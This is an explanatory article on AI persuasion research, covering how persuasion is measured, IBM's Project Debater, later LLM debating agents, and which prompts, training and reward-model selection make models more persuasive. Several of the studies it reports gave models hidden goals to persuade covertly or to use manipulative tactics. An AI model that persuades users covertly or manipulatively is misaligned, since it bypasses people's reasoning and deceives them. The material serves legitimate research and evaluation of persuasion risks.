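# How conversational AI persuades, jokes and debates, and how far people trust it

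## What it means for a machine to persuade, and how persuasion and trust are measured

Conversational AI is software that answers people in ordinary language. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask these systems for facts and advice, and the conversation can change their opinions. Research on this effect grew rapidly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It now covers vaccination, elections, conspiracy theories, shopping and charitable giving, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). AI systems have shifted opinions further than world-champion debaters did in text chats, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Understanding how such shifts are measured and compared takes a few definitions and some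 simple arithmetic.

### Persuasion and manipulation

To persuade someone is to change what they think or do by communicating with them. This deliberately broad definition covers both a doctor who explains the results of a drug trial and a salesman who invents a deadline. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning instead of giving them reasons they can inspect.

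El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion broadly to include both rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and argument, and manipulation, which includes deception. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Most experiments use the broader definition, so a finding that a chatbot persuades people does not show whether it did so honestly.

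Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of Irving, who has run out of good reasons for a woman to change her plans but can still charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty or threaten to sulk. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. This definition fits subliminal advertising but fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, because people notice them. If manipulation must instead bypass a person's reasoning completely, none of Irving's tactics counts. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter on attempts to define manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture the idea.

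Suppose a chatbot gives a voter twelve true claims in favour of a policy and none against it. The voter can check every claim, but the overall picture is still lopsided. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give the selective use of facts as an example of persuasion with no clear line between the rational and the manipulative. In practice, persuaders also combine the two. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who both cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body to get them exercising.

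Researchers can measure the method and the result separately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, did this with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, some of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in two conditions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they suggested no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. They then counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured how much people's beliefs and choices changed. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. The researchers call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because they could not tell from a changed belief which part of the conversation had changed it. The same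 limit applies to almost any experiment that only compares ratings before and after.

### How a language model comes to argue a case

Many definitions of lying and manipulation refer to the speaker's intentions, but it is controversial whether AI systems have any. Jones and Bergen avoid this question by asking instead how persuasive text arises.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a system that developers train to continue text. They first train it on hundreds of billions of words, some of which people wrote to persuade others, so the model can learn patterns of argument. To produce a reply, the model calculates how likely each possible next word (or fragment of a word) is, given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

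Developers then change the model's behaviour through post-training, which is further training after it has learned from large amounts of text. They may also build a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and use the scores to train the first model or to choose the best of several drafts. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the trained model receives before the user's first message. It does not change the model itself.

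Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used all of these tools to make models more persuasive. They trained some models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to select the highest-scoring of 12 or 20 drafts at every turn. Their prompts ranged from detailed rhetorical strategies to a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

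### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

Persuasion can change a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. A belief is about a matter of fact, such as whether the moon landings were staged, and can be true or false. An attitude is how far a person agrees with a position, such as "the government should build more social housing", and researchers usually record it on a scale from 0 to 100. Behaviour is what a person does, such as signing a petition, donating, voting or buying something.

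A single conversation can change some of a person's beliefs about a topic but not others. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which chatbots weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary or natural, but not their belief that it is nice.

The gap between attitudes and behaviour matters more for reading the research, because most studies measure only attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Their chatbots argued for real petitions, which participants could then sign with their own name and email address. Across 15 versions of the AI conversation, the effect on support for a petition had practically no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). An estimate from only 15 points is rough, but a second study with eight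 persuasion strategies also found no significant correlation. So the method that changes attitudes most may not be the one that produces the most signatures.

Some studies ask people how persuasive a message seemed, which Noels and colleagues class as a proxy. This is a weaker measure because a reader can admire an argument without changing their opinion.

### The standard experiment

Most of the stronger studies follow roughly the same procedure:

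1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues, in both the 2025 study and the contests with debaters, used three rating items for each issue, so that less hangs on one hasty click.
2. Software assigns the participant at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group.
3. The participant has the conversation. In the 2025 study it could run from two to ten turns, and the average was seven turns over nine minutes.
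4. The participant answers the same rating questions again.
5. Researchers compare the average ratings of the groups.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and even traits nobody asked about, so any later difference between them beyond chance comes from the conversation.

What that difference means depends on the control group. Many recent studies use an active control, in which people also talk to a chatbot, but about something unrelated. This removes any effect of chatting with a machine or answering the same question twice. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group flip over static information cards that favoured one side. Their results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is a harder test. The same chatbot could therefore have a small effect when compared with the cards and a large one when compared with an active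 control.

Randomisation protects the comparison only while people stay in the study. If people annoyed by the chatbot tend to leave before the second rating, the remaining group looks more persuaded than it should. In the 2025 study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and there was some evidence that dropout rates differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reran the analysis using the missing participants' first ratings as their second, which assumes the conversation did not change their views, and the main findings held.

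A control group is less help in ruling out politeness, because people who have spent nine minutes with a chatbot arguing for higher taxes can guess which answer the researchers hope for, while people who chatted about an unrelated topic cannot. Follow-up surveys help by showing whether the effect lasts. One month after people talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues argue from their own follow-up that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please.

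### Reading the size of an effect

The persuasive effect is the average difference in outcome between people whom the researchers randomly assigned to a persuasive conversation and those they assigned to a control. Take an invented case. Two groups both start with an average rating of 50. The group that talks to the persuasive chatbot ends at 60, and the control group ends at 51:

(60 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 9 percentage points

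The treated group's average rating rose by ten points, but it would probably have risen by one point anyway. Random assignment gives the groups nearly equal starting averages, so researchers often compare the final ratings (60 − 51) and use the first ratings only to make the estimate more precise.

An effect of nine points on a 0 to 100 scale is hard to compare with one of half a point on a seven-point scale, so researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If the SD in the example is 30, the effect is 9 / 30 = 0.3 SD. In a group with more uniform opinions and an SD of 20, the same nine-point effect would be 0.45 SD, so the result depends on the group surveyed as well as on the chatbot.

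The size of an effect also depends on what the study subtracted. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and their agreement with it fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.84 SD. This is a plain before-and-after change, so although it is almost three times as large as the invented effect, the two are not directly comparable. Every group talked to ChatGPT about a misconception, so there was no unrelated chat to subtract. The participants had also qualified by agreeing with the misconception a few minutes earlier, and some of them would likely have given a lower rating the second time even without the conversation. The design is sound for the study's purpose, which was to compare people who had seen different warnings about ChatGPT.

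An effect of nine points does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Imagine 100 people, half at 30 on the scale (opposed) and half at 70 (in favour). Suppose that nobody's rating would have moved without the conversation.

| What happens | Average shift | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up 9 points | 9 points | 0 |
| 18 opponents jump from 30 to 80, nobody else moves | 9 points | 18 |

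Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine. This describes the average fairly, but it can make the effect sound too gentle. In the contests with debaters, the AI's average effect was about 14 points, yet 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. Opponents have more room to move, and some start close to the middle. The 48% also includes any who would have changed their minds anyway, because it isn't adjusted against a control group.

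When the outcome is yes or no, an effect in percentage points translates directly into a number of people. In the petition study, an effect of 19.7 percentage points on signing means that about 20 more people per hundred signed than in the control group.

### Trust, reliance and being persuaded anyway

Trust is a listener's belief that a speaker is competent, honest or well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds risk to the definition, describing trust as accepting being vulnerable to the other party. Some philosophers conclude that people can only rely on machines, not trust them. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recounts the argument that a machine doesn't understand anyone's vulnerability and so cannot betray it.

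Reliance means acting on a system's advice. To observe it, researchers commonly ask a person to make a decision, show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes two errors, accepting incorrect advice (over-reliance) and rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Good results alone do not show that a person has avoided both. If a system is right 80 times in 100, a user who accepts all its advice will also be right 80 times, without judging whether any of it is correct.

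Calibrated trust, which is higher when the system is right and lower when it is wrong, would help that user. The idea comes from Lee and See's work, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies it to the false statements that language models sometimes produce.

How much people say they trust an AI is a poor predictor of how much they rely on it. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts such as teaching assistants more than AI, but relied more on the AI because it was available at any hour and they could make mistakes in private. It also matters which kind of trust a questionnaire asks about. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants in every condition switched from approving of an expert to rejecting the expert after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust analyzed, only trust in the AI's competence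 predicted reliance, so someone could find a chatbot cold or insincere and still take its advice. The evidence for the link between trust in competence and reliance was fairly weak (p = .040).

Persuasion can also survive distrust because people can assess an argument separately from the speaker. A statistic about rents may be worth knowing whoever supplies it. Knowing the source may not matter much either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels naming an AI or a human author made no significant difference to how far opinions moved, although 94.6% of participants who saw a label believed the label. But people can believe that a machine wrote a message without distrusting it, so this finding doesn't directly show that persuasion survives distrust.

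DiGiuseppe and Robison tested distrust more directly. Before the conversation, they told some participants that ChatGPT had been trained on data skewed towards the opposing political party, and showed them a photo of OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. The warning reduced the average change in opinion by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more than the others, but 22.1% of them still fully reversed their view, compared with 34.4% of unwarned participants.

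## How debating systems work and how they have performed against people

Formal debate was one of the first public tests of machine persuasion. Two sides argue for and against a set statement, the motion, in speeches of fixed length, and an audience or a panel of judges decides who won. IBM began building Project Debater for such contests in 2012 and put it on stage against expert debaters in 2018 and 2019. The system came before ChatGPT and worked quite differently. IBM chained together many smaller programs, so its researchers could often trace a bad speech to the step that caused the problem. In *An autonomous debating system*, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) describe four main parts: one finds arguments in newspapers, one supplies general arguments from a stored collection, one answers the opponent and one assembles the speech.

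### Finding claims and evidence

The first part takes the motion and finds sentences that argue for or against it in about 400 million newspaper and journal articles. IBM's software split these articles into close to ten billion sentences in advance and indexed each one by its words, the people and organisations in it and the Wikipedia topics it touched on, so the system only has to search the index when a motion arrives.

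Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues describe the search in *Corpus Wide Argument Mining* (2019). One query looks for sentences that contain a word associated with research, the word "that", the topic, and a positive or negative word, in that order but with gaps allowed. For gambling, it found a sentence in which the University of Glasgow warns that gambling is a public health issue with potential for harm. The system runs the most promising queries first and stops at 12,000 sentences for each kind of evidence. A neural network trained on 198,457 hand-labelled sentences then ranks the results by how likely they are to be evidence. Other programs work out which side each sentence supports.

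IBM cared more about avoiding bad arguments than about finding every good one. If nine in ten retrieved arguments are sound, a speech that uses three of them has a 27% chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.9³). IBM therefore set strict thresholds, and the system threw away a lot of usable material. It also missed any argument that didn't fit one of its query patterns.

Some bad arguments still got through. One of the most common errors was putting a sentence on the wrong side of the debate. Other arguments matched the wording of the motion but not its context. For the motion "We should increase the use of artificial insemination", the system offered arguments about livestock. For "We should not subsidize athletes", it listed the ways sport damages athletes' health and only partly addressed whether to subsidise them.

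### The store of general arguments

Debaters with an unfamiliar motion and a few minutes to prepare often fall back on arguments that fit many topics. In *Argument Invention from First Principles*, Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019) set out to list such arguments and predict which suit a new motion. Project Debater's second part uses this approach. It selects the classes of argument that apply to a motion and passes on texts that people wrote or edited in advance, including counter-arguments, quotations, analogies and ways of framing the whole debate.

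In *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, project leader Noam Slonim told Amer that opponents of a ban on alcohol or organ sales can warn that it would create a black market. But the word "ban" in a motion isn't enough to show that this argument applies, since nobody expects a ban on internet cookies to create a black market.

Picking the wrong classes does more damage than including a stray newspaper sentence. On one test motion, the system picked poorly matched classes, which put a large amount of off-topic material in its speeches.

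### Answering the opponent

Before the opponent speaks, the rebuttal part lists claims they might make, using the newspapers, the store and, for a few motions, iDebate, an online collection of debate arguments. IBM's Watson software then turns the opponent's speech into text. The system checks which of the expected claims are in it and passes on a prepared reply to each.

*Towards Effective Rebuttal* (Lavee, Orbach and colleagues, 2019) tested how well IBM's software could predict what a person would argue. The researchers recorded 400 speeches by expert debaters on 200 motions. For each speech, the software found an average of 12.2 claims that the speaker might make. Annotators judged that speakers made about a third of these claims, and that 87.3% of speeches contained at least one.

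Recognising the claims was much harder, because speakers made only 5.6% of them explicitly. For example, a debater can imply that compulsory voting is undemocratic by saying that people have a right not to vote and that the state shouldn't penalise them for using it. Lavee and colleagues tested matching methods on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The two methods they trained on examples reached no more than 0.57, while a simpler comparison of word meanings got above 0.62. These were first attempts, and the finished system combined several components. *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (2019) reports similar trouble with claims from the store, where a method that compared sentences did worse than always guessing the claim that speakers made most often. It also found that even when the opponent had made the claim, the prepared reply didn't fit about 13%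 of the time.

### Assembling a timed speech

The last part receives everything the others have found. It removes repetition, groups the remaining arguments by meaning and gives each group a theme, such as "poverty". Then it chooses which groups to use, smooths the wording and fits the text into a fixed template. A speech synthesiser reads out the result.

This part fails when the other parts supply too little material. The system's speeches averaged 1,496 words on the motions where it did best and 793 on those where it did worst. At 130 words a minute, a common rough estimate of speaking speed, 793 words fill about six of the ten minutes allowed.

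Slonim and colleagues also counted the sources of the system's words across 78 motions. Newspaper arguments supplied 41.8%, the store 27.0% and stock phrases 17.6%. Rebuttals and the lines introducing them made up less than 14%, so the system mostly built its own case, with some ability to respond to its opponent.

### The test on 78 topics

Slonim and colleagues compared Project Debater's opening speeches on 78 unfamiliar motions with speeches from other sources. For each motion, 15 online annotators read the speeches without knowing who or what had written them, and rated from 1 to 5 whether each was a good opening speech. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic method, including GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had adapted to write speeches. Its scores were close to those of the human experts, but significantly lower.

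In a second test, twenty annotators per motion read an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert and a second speech by the machine. They then rated whether the machine had given a "decent performance". Its average rating was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions, and 3 (neutral) or lower on only three.

That is a low bar, and the test was easier than a real debate. The human expert had recorded the opposing speech in reply to another person's opening, so it did not respond to the machine's own case. The annotators read the speeches instead of hearing them, and they did not rate a human debater in the machine's role. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluation is partial and that there is no agreed measure of winning a debate.

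The range of topics was limited too. IBM chose the 2018 motions from a curated list, according to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*. It also picked the 2019 motion, Government Technology reported, though it had never used that motion in training. The search method worked only on topics that had a Wikipedia article and had been discussed in the newspapers. A good score on 78 motions of this kind is weak evidence of how well the system would debate a local planning dispute or last week's news. In Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, the computer scientist Chris Reed, who was in the audience in 2019, called the project a tour de force of engineering but thought its missteps on stage showed how difficult argument is.

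### The debate with Harish Natarajan

On 11 February 2019, Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championships, in front of about 800 people in San Francisco. The machine argued that the government should subsidise preschool, and Natarajan argued against. Both received the motion 15 minutes before the start. They took turns giving a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute second speech and a two-minute closing speech.

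Project Debater cited a range of studies and argued that preschool helps break the cycle of poverty. Natarajan replied that government budgets are limited, that subsidies often become handouts to the middle class and that some families still could not afford a place. He responded to specific points in the machine's case. The machine's second speech seemed more like a continuation of its first, according to CNN (2019), and it kept its best counter-arguments for the end. One would expect this from a system that had so much trouble recognising what its opponent had said.

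The audience voted before and after the debate. CNN reported the shares for and against, and the undecided share is what remains:

| Position | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
| Undecided or no answer | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan won because the winner of this kind of debate is the side whose share of the vote rises more between the start and the end (*Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates*, 2016). In a debate on whether "Millennials don't stand a chance", for example, the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5. Both sides can gain because undecided people make up their minds.

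Project Debater would have won 62 to 30 on the final vote alone, but largely because it had the popular side. Most of the people who voted for it had agreed with its position before its first speech. Counting the swing in votes takes these starting positions into account.

Slonim and colleagues point out that scoring a debate by the swing in votes favours the side that starts with less support. The machine started with 79% of the audience, so it could win over at most another 21%, while Natarajan could win over as much as 87%. He gained 17 of those 87 points, or about a fifth. Allowing for this bias doesn't change the machine's defeat, because it lost supporters overall.

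The totals also don't show how many individuals changed position. The same table would result if 17% of the audience switched directly from support to opposition, or if some supporters became undecided while an equal number of undecided people joined the opposition. VentureBeat (2019) reported a draw, with 17% of people on each side changing their minds. This doesn't fit CNN's totals, and the most likely explanation is that the reporter mistook one side's loss and the other side's equal gain for two separate shifts.

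In another poll after the debate, more than half the audience said Project Debater had taught them more about the subject, while about 20% said Natarajan had. So people can learn more from one speaker but move towards the other's position.

Project Debater did better in one of its two debates in June 2018, when it argued for more use of telemedicine against Dan Zafrir, an Israeli debate expert. Nine people in a smaller audience switched to its side, and it won. Neither result is strong evidence of machines' general ability, because one debate can't separate the speaker's skill from the strength of the case. That would require the debaters to swap sides and argue the motion again.

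IBM later put parts of the system to other uses. For the television programme *That's Debatable*, these parts sorted thousands of arguments from viewers and turned them into short speeches for each side, as *Project Debater APIs* (2021) describes.

### What language models changed

In 2021, Slonim and colleagues assumed that no single model trained end to end could readily hold a debate. Language models proved this wrong within a few years. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) uses one short prompt to request a persuasive 600-word opening speech on a given topic from a model. Project Debater needed a newspaper index, a store of arguments and a template for the same job. A language model can also take the opponent's whole speech as input and answer a point that the speaker only implied, which was Project Debater's weakest step.

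A single model may also invent evidence, lose track of the argument over several speeches or exceed its time limit. Developers have therefore restored some of the structure of earlier systems, usually by running several copies of the model as agents, each with its own instructions and tools.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, built Agent4Debate, a debating system with four agents. One searches the web for material, a second analyses the debate and drafts an outline, a third writes the speech and a fourth reviews it. The writer can ask for more evidence, and the reviewer can send a draft back until it is good enough. To find out which agents mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and had the full system debate the reduced one, with three rounds of scoring by a model judge (a language model that scores texts in place of people). Search helped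 more than analysis or review. The full system took 2.12 of the 3 available points against the version without search, 1.93 against the version without a reviewer and 1.76 against the version without an analyst.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Agent4Debate against ten human debaters, each with two to four years of training, and gave them two days to prepare for each motion. All the debates were in Chinese, and three experienced human judges voted on each one. Across 30 debates between a person and the system, the system averaged 1.78 points to the humans' 1.22, or about 59% of the points.

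The system's lead depended on which language model it used. In a ranking based on human judges' votes across 200 debates, the versions that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o placed above the human debaters as a group, and the four other versions placed below them. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are far stronger. The ten human debaters were experienced amateurs, considerably below Natarajan's level.

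A model judge gave the system 2.58 points and the humans 0.42 in the same 30 debates, a much wider gap than the human judges' scores showed. The humans' arguments were spoken and then transcribed by software, with verbal tics and transcription errors included, and the model judge marked them down heavily for language. It also penalised them for not citing sources, which people rarely do in speech. Zhang and colleagues think that the human judges looked more at logic and rebuttal. The transcripts may have lost the debaters some of the human judges' votes too, and they certainly took away the advantage of a good voice.

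### Planning attack, defence and time

Debaters don't have time to answer every point, so good ones choose which attacks to answer and when to return to their own best argument. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to build this skill into a system called TreeDebater.

Before the debate, TreeDebater takes each claim it might make and generates possible attacks on it, replies to those attacks, and so on. The result is a branching "rehearsal tree". Scoring models rate each argument on its own, and the system then corrects the rating for what the opponent could do about it:

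strength of an argument = its own score − γ × (strength of the best reply to it)

The discount γ reflects the chance that nobody will pursue the point further. The strength of the reply is calculated in the same way, from the best answer to it, and so on until no turns remain.

In an invented example with γ = 0.5, a claim scores 0.8 and the opponent has two possible attacks, A, which scores 0.7, and B, which scores 0.5. If TreeDebater looks only one step ahead, A is the bigger threat, and the claim is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. But if TreeDebater has an answer to A that scores 0.6 and no answer to B, A is worth only 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 when it looks one step further, while B is still worth 0.5. The opponent should then choose B, so the claim is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Chess programs look ahead in much the same way, but here every number depends on a model's rating of an argument.

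During the debate, a second tree records which claims each side has made and which are under attack. The system uses it to list its possible moves: propose a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack the opponent's claims or rebut an attack. Agent4Debate mostly used its second speeches to answer what the opponent had just said, while TreeDebater more often returned to its own earlier claims, as did the human experts whose debates the researchers analysed. TreeDebater had anticipated more than half of its possible moves in the rehearsal trees. These trees apply IBM's old method of listing what the opponent might say, but a model can now write the list for any topic.

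Language models are bad at writing to a set length, and some words take longer to say than others, so TreeDebater converts each draft to audio, times it and adjusts the word limit until the speech fits the time allowed.

Wang and colleagues tested TreeDebater against Agent4Debate, with no human debaters. Both systems spoke in synthetic voices, and listeners voted before and after each 20-minute debate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash inside both systems, 46% of votes shifted towards TreeDebater and 13% towards Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek-V3, another language model, the figures were 40% and 30%. The first comparison covered only four motions, each debated twice before three listeners, for a total of 24 votes. Agent4Debate also kept running over time, and the researchers cut its speeches off at the limit, which may explain some of TreeDebater's advantage.

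In the DeepSeek test, the systems debated each of the seven motions twice, swapping sides, whereas the San Francisco debaters did not swap. The side against the motion won both times on three motions, and the side in favour won both times on a fourth. So when two debaters are about equally good, the motion can determine which side wins. Quite possibly, some of Natarajan's 17 points were due to the side he argued.

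Many newer systems have likewise met only other machines. *R-Debater* (2025) revives the idea of a store by retrieving material from an "argumentative memory", and 20 members of a university debate association rated its speeches alongside those of three other automatic systems. Such tests can show that one design beats another. They can't show how either would do against a good human debater. (Researchers also set two models against each other to help a judge find the right answer to a question, but there the aim is truth and not victory.)

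### Evidence-heavy debate

American policy debate is a harder format for a machine. Two teams give eight speeches in total, question each other between speeches and support nearly everything they say with "cards", which are long quotations with a source and a one-line summary. Specialist judges expect a reply to every argument. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system built for this format that draws on more than three million cards students had used in tournaments. Teams of AI agents build each piece of the case in turn. To support a claimed benefit of the plan, they look for evidence of the current situation, what the plan would change and why the change matters. A reviewing agent returns weak work for revision.

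Five coaches, each with over ten years of experience, rated three arguments by the system and three by people, without knowing which were which. On average, they gave the system's arguments 4.32 out of 5 for quality and the human ones 3.65. For how well each summary matched its quotation, they gave the system 4.81 and the people 4.05. The sample was tiny, but the scores suggest that the cards kept the model close to its sources.

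DeepDebater won 85% of 20 simulated debates. It won nine of ten when it attacked a case that people had written, and eight of ten when it defended its own case against a human-written attack. No human debater responded during the debates, and Google's Gemini judged them. Roush and colleagues also gave the transcripts to two other models, Claude and GPT-4.1, which put the win rate at 80% and 83%. (No whole number of wins in 20 debates gives 83%, and they don't explain the figure.) The agreement between models is weak evidence that people would judge the debates the same way, since the models may all score dense evidence and point-by-point replies highly. Agent4Debate's model judge rated the machine far higher than people did. The label "superpersuasive" is also untested, because nobody measured whether the debates changed a listener's mind.

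### Speaking aloud

In 2019, people's decisive advantage over debating systems seemed to be their voice. Slonim told the Los Angeles Times that delivery is key in debating and that "this is human territory" (*IBM artificial intelligence system debates a human and loses*, 2019). Project Debater spoke from a black box about as tall as a person, in a female voice that was mostly monotonous, though IBM had tried to make it more expressive. Slonim later said that the system relied mainly on facts and logic, and that people were much better at appealing to emotion.

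The vote can't show how much the voice mattered, because Natarajan was also better at rebuttal. A cleaner experiment would have audiences hear the same speech from a person and from a synthesiser, but none of the systems described here was tested that way. The text chats in which AI outdid champion debaters had no voices. DeepDebater has a synthetic voice and an animated face, but the model that judged it read a transcript.

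TreeDebater's listeners heard the debates, and some commented on tone. One gave a second speech 3 out of 5 and called it "too mean", while another found a closing speech's tone convincing. Both systems used synthetic speech, so listeners were mostly comparing words. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by James Flamino and others as evidence that people still found AI debaters less convincing than human ones in live debates.

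Developers have begun to measure delivery, but so far only the human debater's. *PolyDebate* (2026) presents a practice system in which an AI opponent argues with a learner of English debate. The software then assesses the learner's speech, facial expressions and gestures along with the transcript.

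## How prompts, training and personal information change a model's persuasiveness

In a 2025 study of political persuasion in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues separately varied a model's size, its instructions, its training, how it chose between draft replies and what it knew about the listener. This shows how much each factor matters, which a contest between two debating systems does not. Instructions and the choice of replies could substantially change how persuasive the model was, while personal information made very little difference.

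The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political positions relevant to the UK, such as reaching net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. (The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* counts the responses as nearly 77,000 participants.)

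The researchers randomly assigned each person's issue, model and instructions, and whether the model received personal information. They told every model to persuade the person without revealing that goal. Most people in the control group chatted with an AI about a harmless subject such as cats or working from home.

Two groups read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The message shifted opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote it. Conversations with the same models shifted opinions by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did. Much of the effect therefore came from reading one side of the case, and conversation increased it by about half.

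### Model size

Developers make models more capable partly by training them with more computation. If this also made them much more persuasive, whoever could afford the largest models would have a big advantage in shaping public opinion.

To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The smallest shifted opinions by 1.2 points and the largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by 8.7. On average, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. The rise may be slowing among the largest models. The largest Llama used about six times as much computation as the next-largest Llama but shifted opinions by only 0.75 points more, compared with the 1.4 expected from the average trend. The two estimates are too imprecise to show whether the rise is slowing.

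Size predicted persuasiveness much less well among models that companies had post-trained themselves. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, though the researchers believe that both are considerably larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by only 8.6 points. Across all the conditions of the third experiment, the newer GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2-point gain that the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

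The researchers attribute the gap between the two versions to post-training. This is plausible, but it assumes OpenAI changed nothing else, and the company keeps its methods secret. The sizes of commercial models are also guesses. The paper and its supplement give estimates of the computation behind GPT-4o that differ by a factor of four.

### Instructions in the prompt

The researchers also tested eight sets of instructions. The table compares seven strategies, most of them from research on how people persuade each other, with the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The claim counts include only claims that a fact-checker could check, and they come from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

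| Instruction | Change in effect (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence, especially new ones | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a professional advocate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Be as persuasive as you can | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell personal stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
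| Listen at length, then argue ("deep canvassing") | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Models given the simple instruction shifted opinions by 8.34 points, while those told to use facts and evidence shifted them by 10.60, or 27% more. This fits poorly with theories that voters mostly defend their political identity and disregard evidence. It fits better with research in which new information moves people of all parties in roughly the same direction.

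The poor result for deep canvassing doesn't show that the method fails when people use it. A model with this instruction spent its first turns asking questions, and participants could leave after two turns, so some may have seen little argument. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may not find a machine's empathy convincing. The storytelling instruction told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, so it had to make that person up.

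### Training on successful conversations

To choose conversations for the models to imitate, the researchers first predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which participants' opinions moved furthest beyond the prediction, and used most of these to train two Llama models, a small one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest one, with 405 billion.

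The two models gained an average of 0.26 points from this training, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that each conversation had only one listener. If that person's opinion moved 30 points, the chatbot may have argued very well, or the person may have been unsure to begin with or careless with the slider. Training on such examples therefore teaches a model to copy many ordinary conversations that happened to go well.

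### Choosing replies with a reward model

The reward model worked better. To build it, Hackenburg and colleagues started with conversations from the first experiment, where they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. They cut every conversation into partial versions (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on). Then they trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuaded the person would be at the end.

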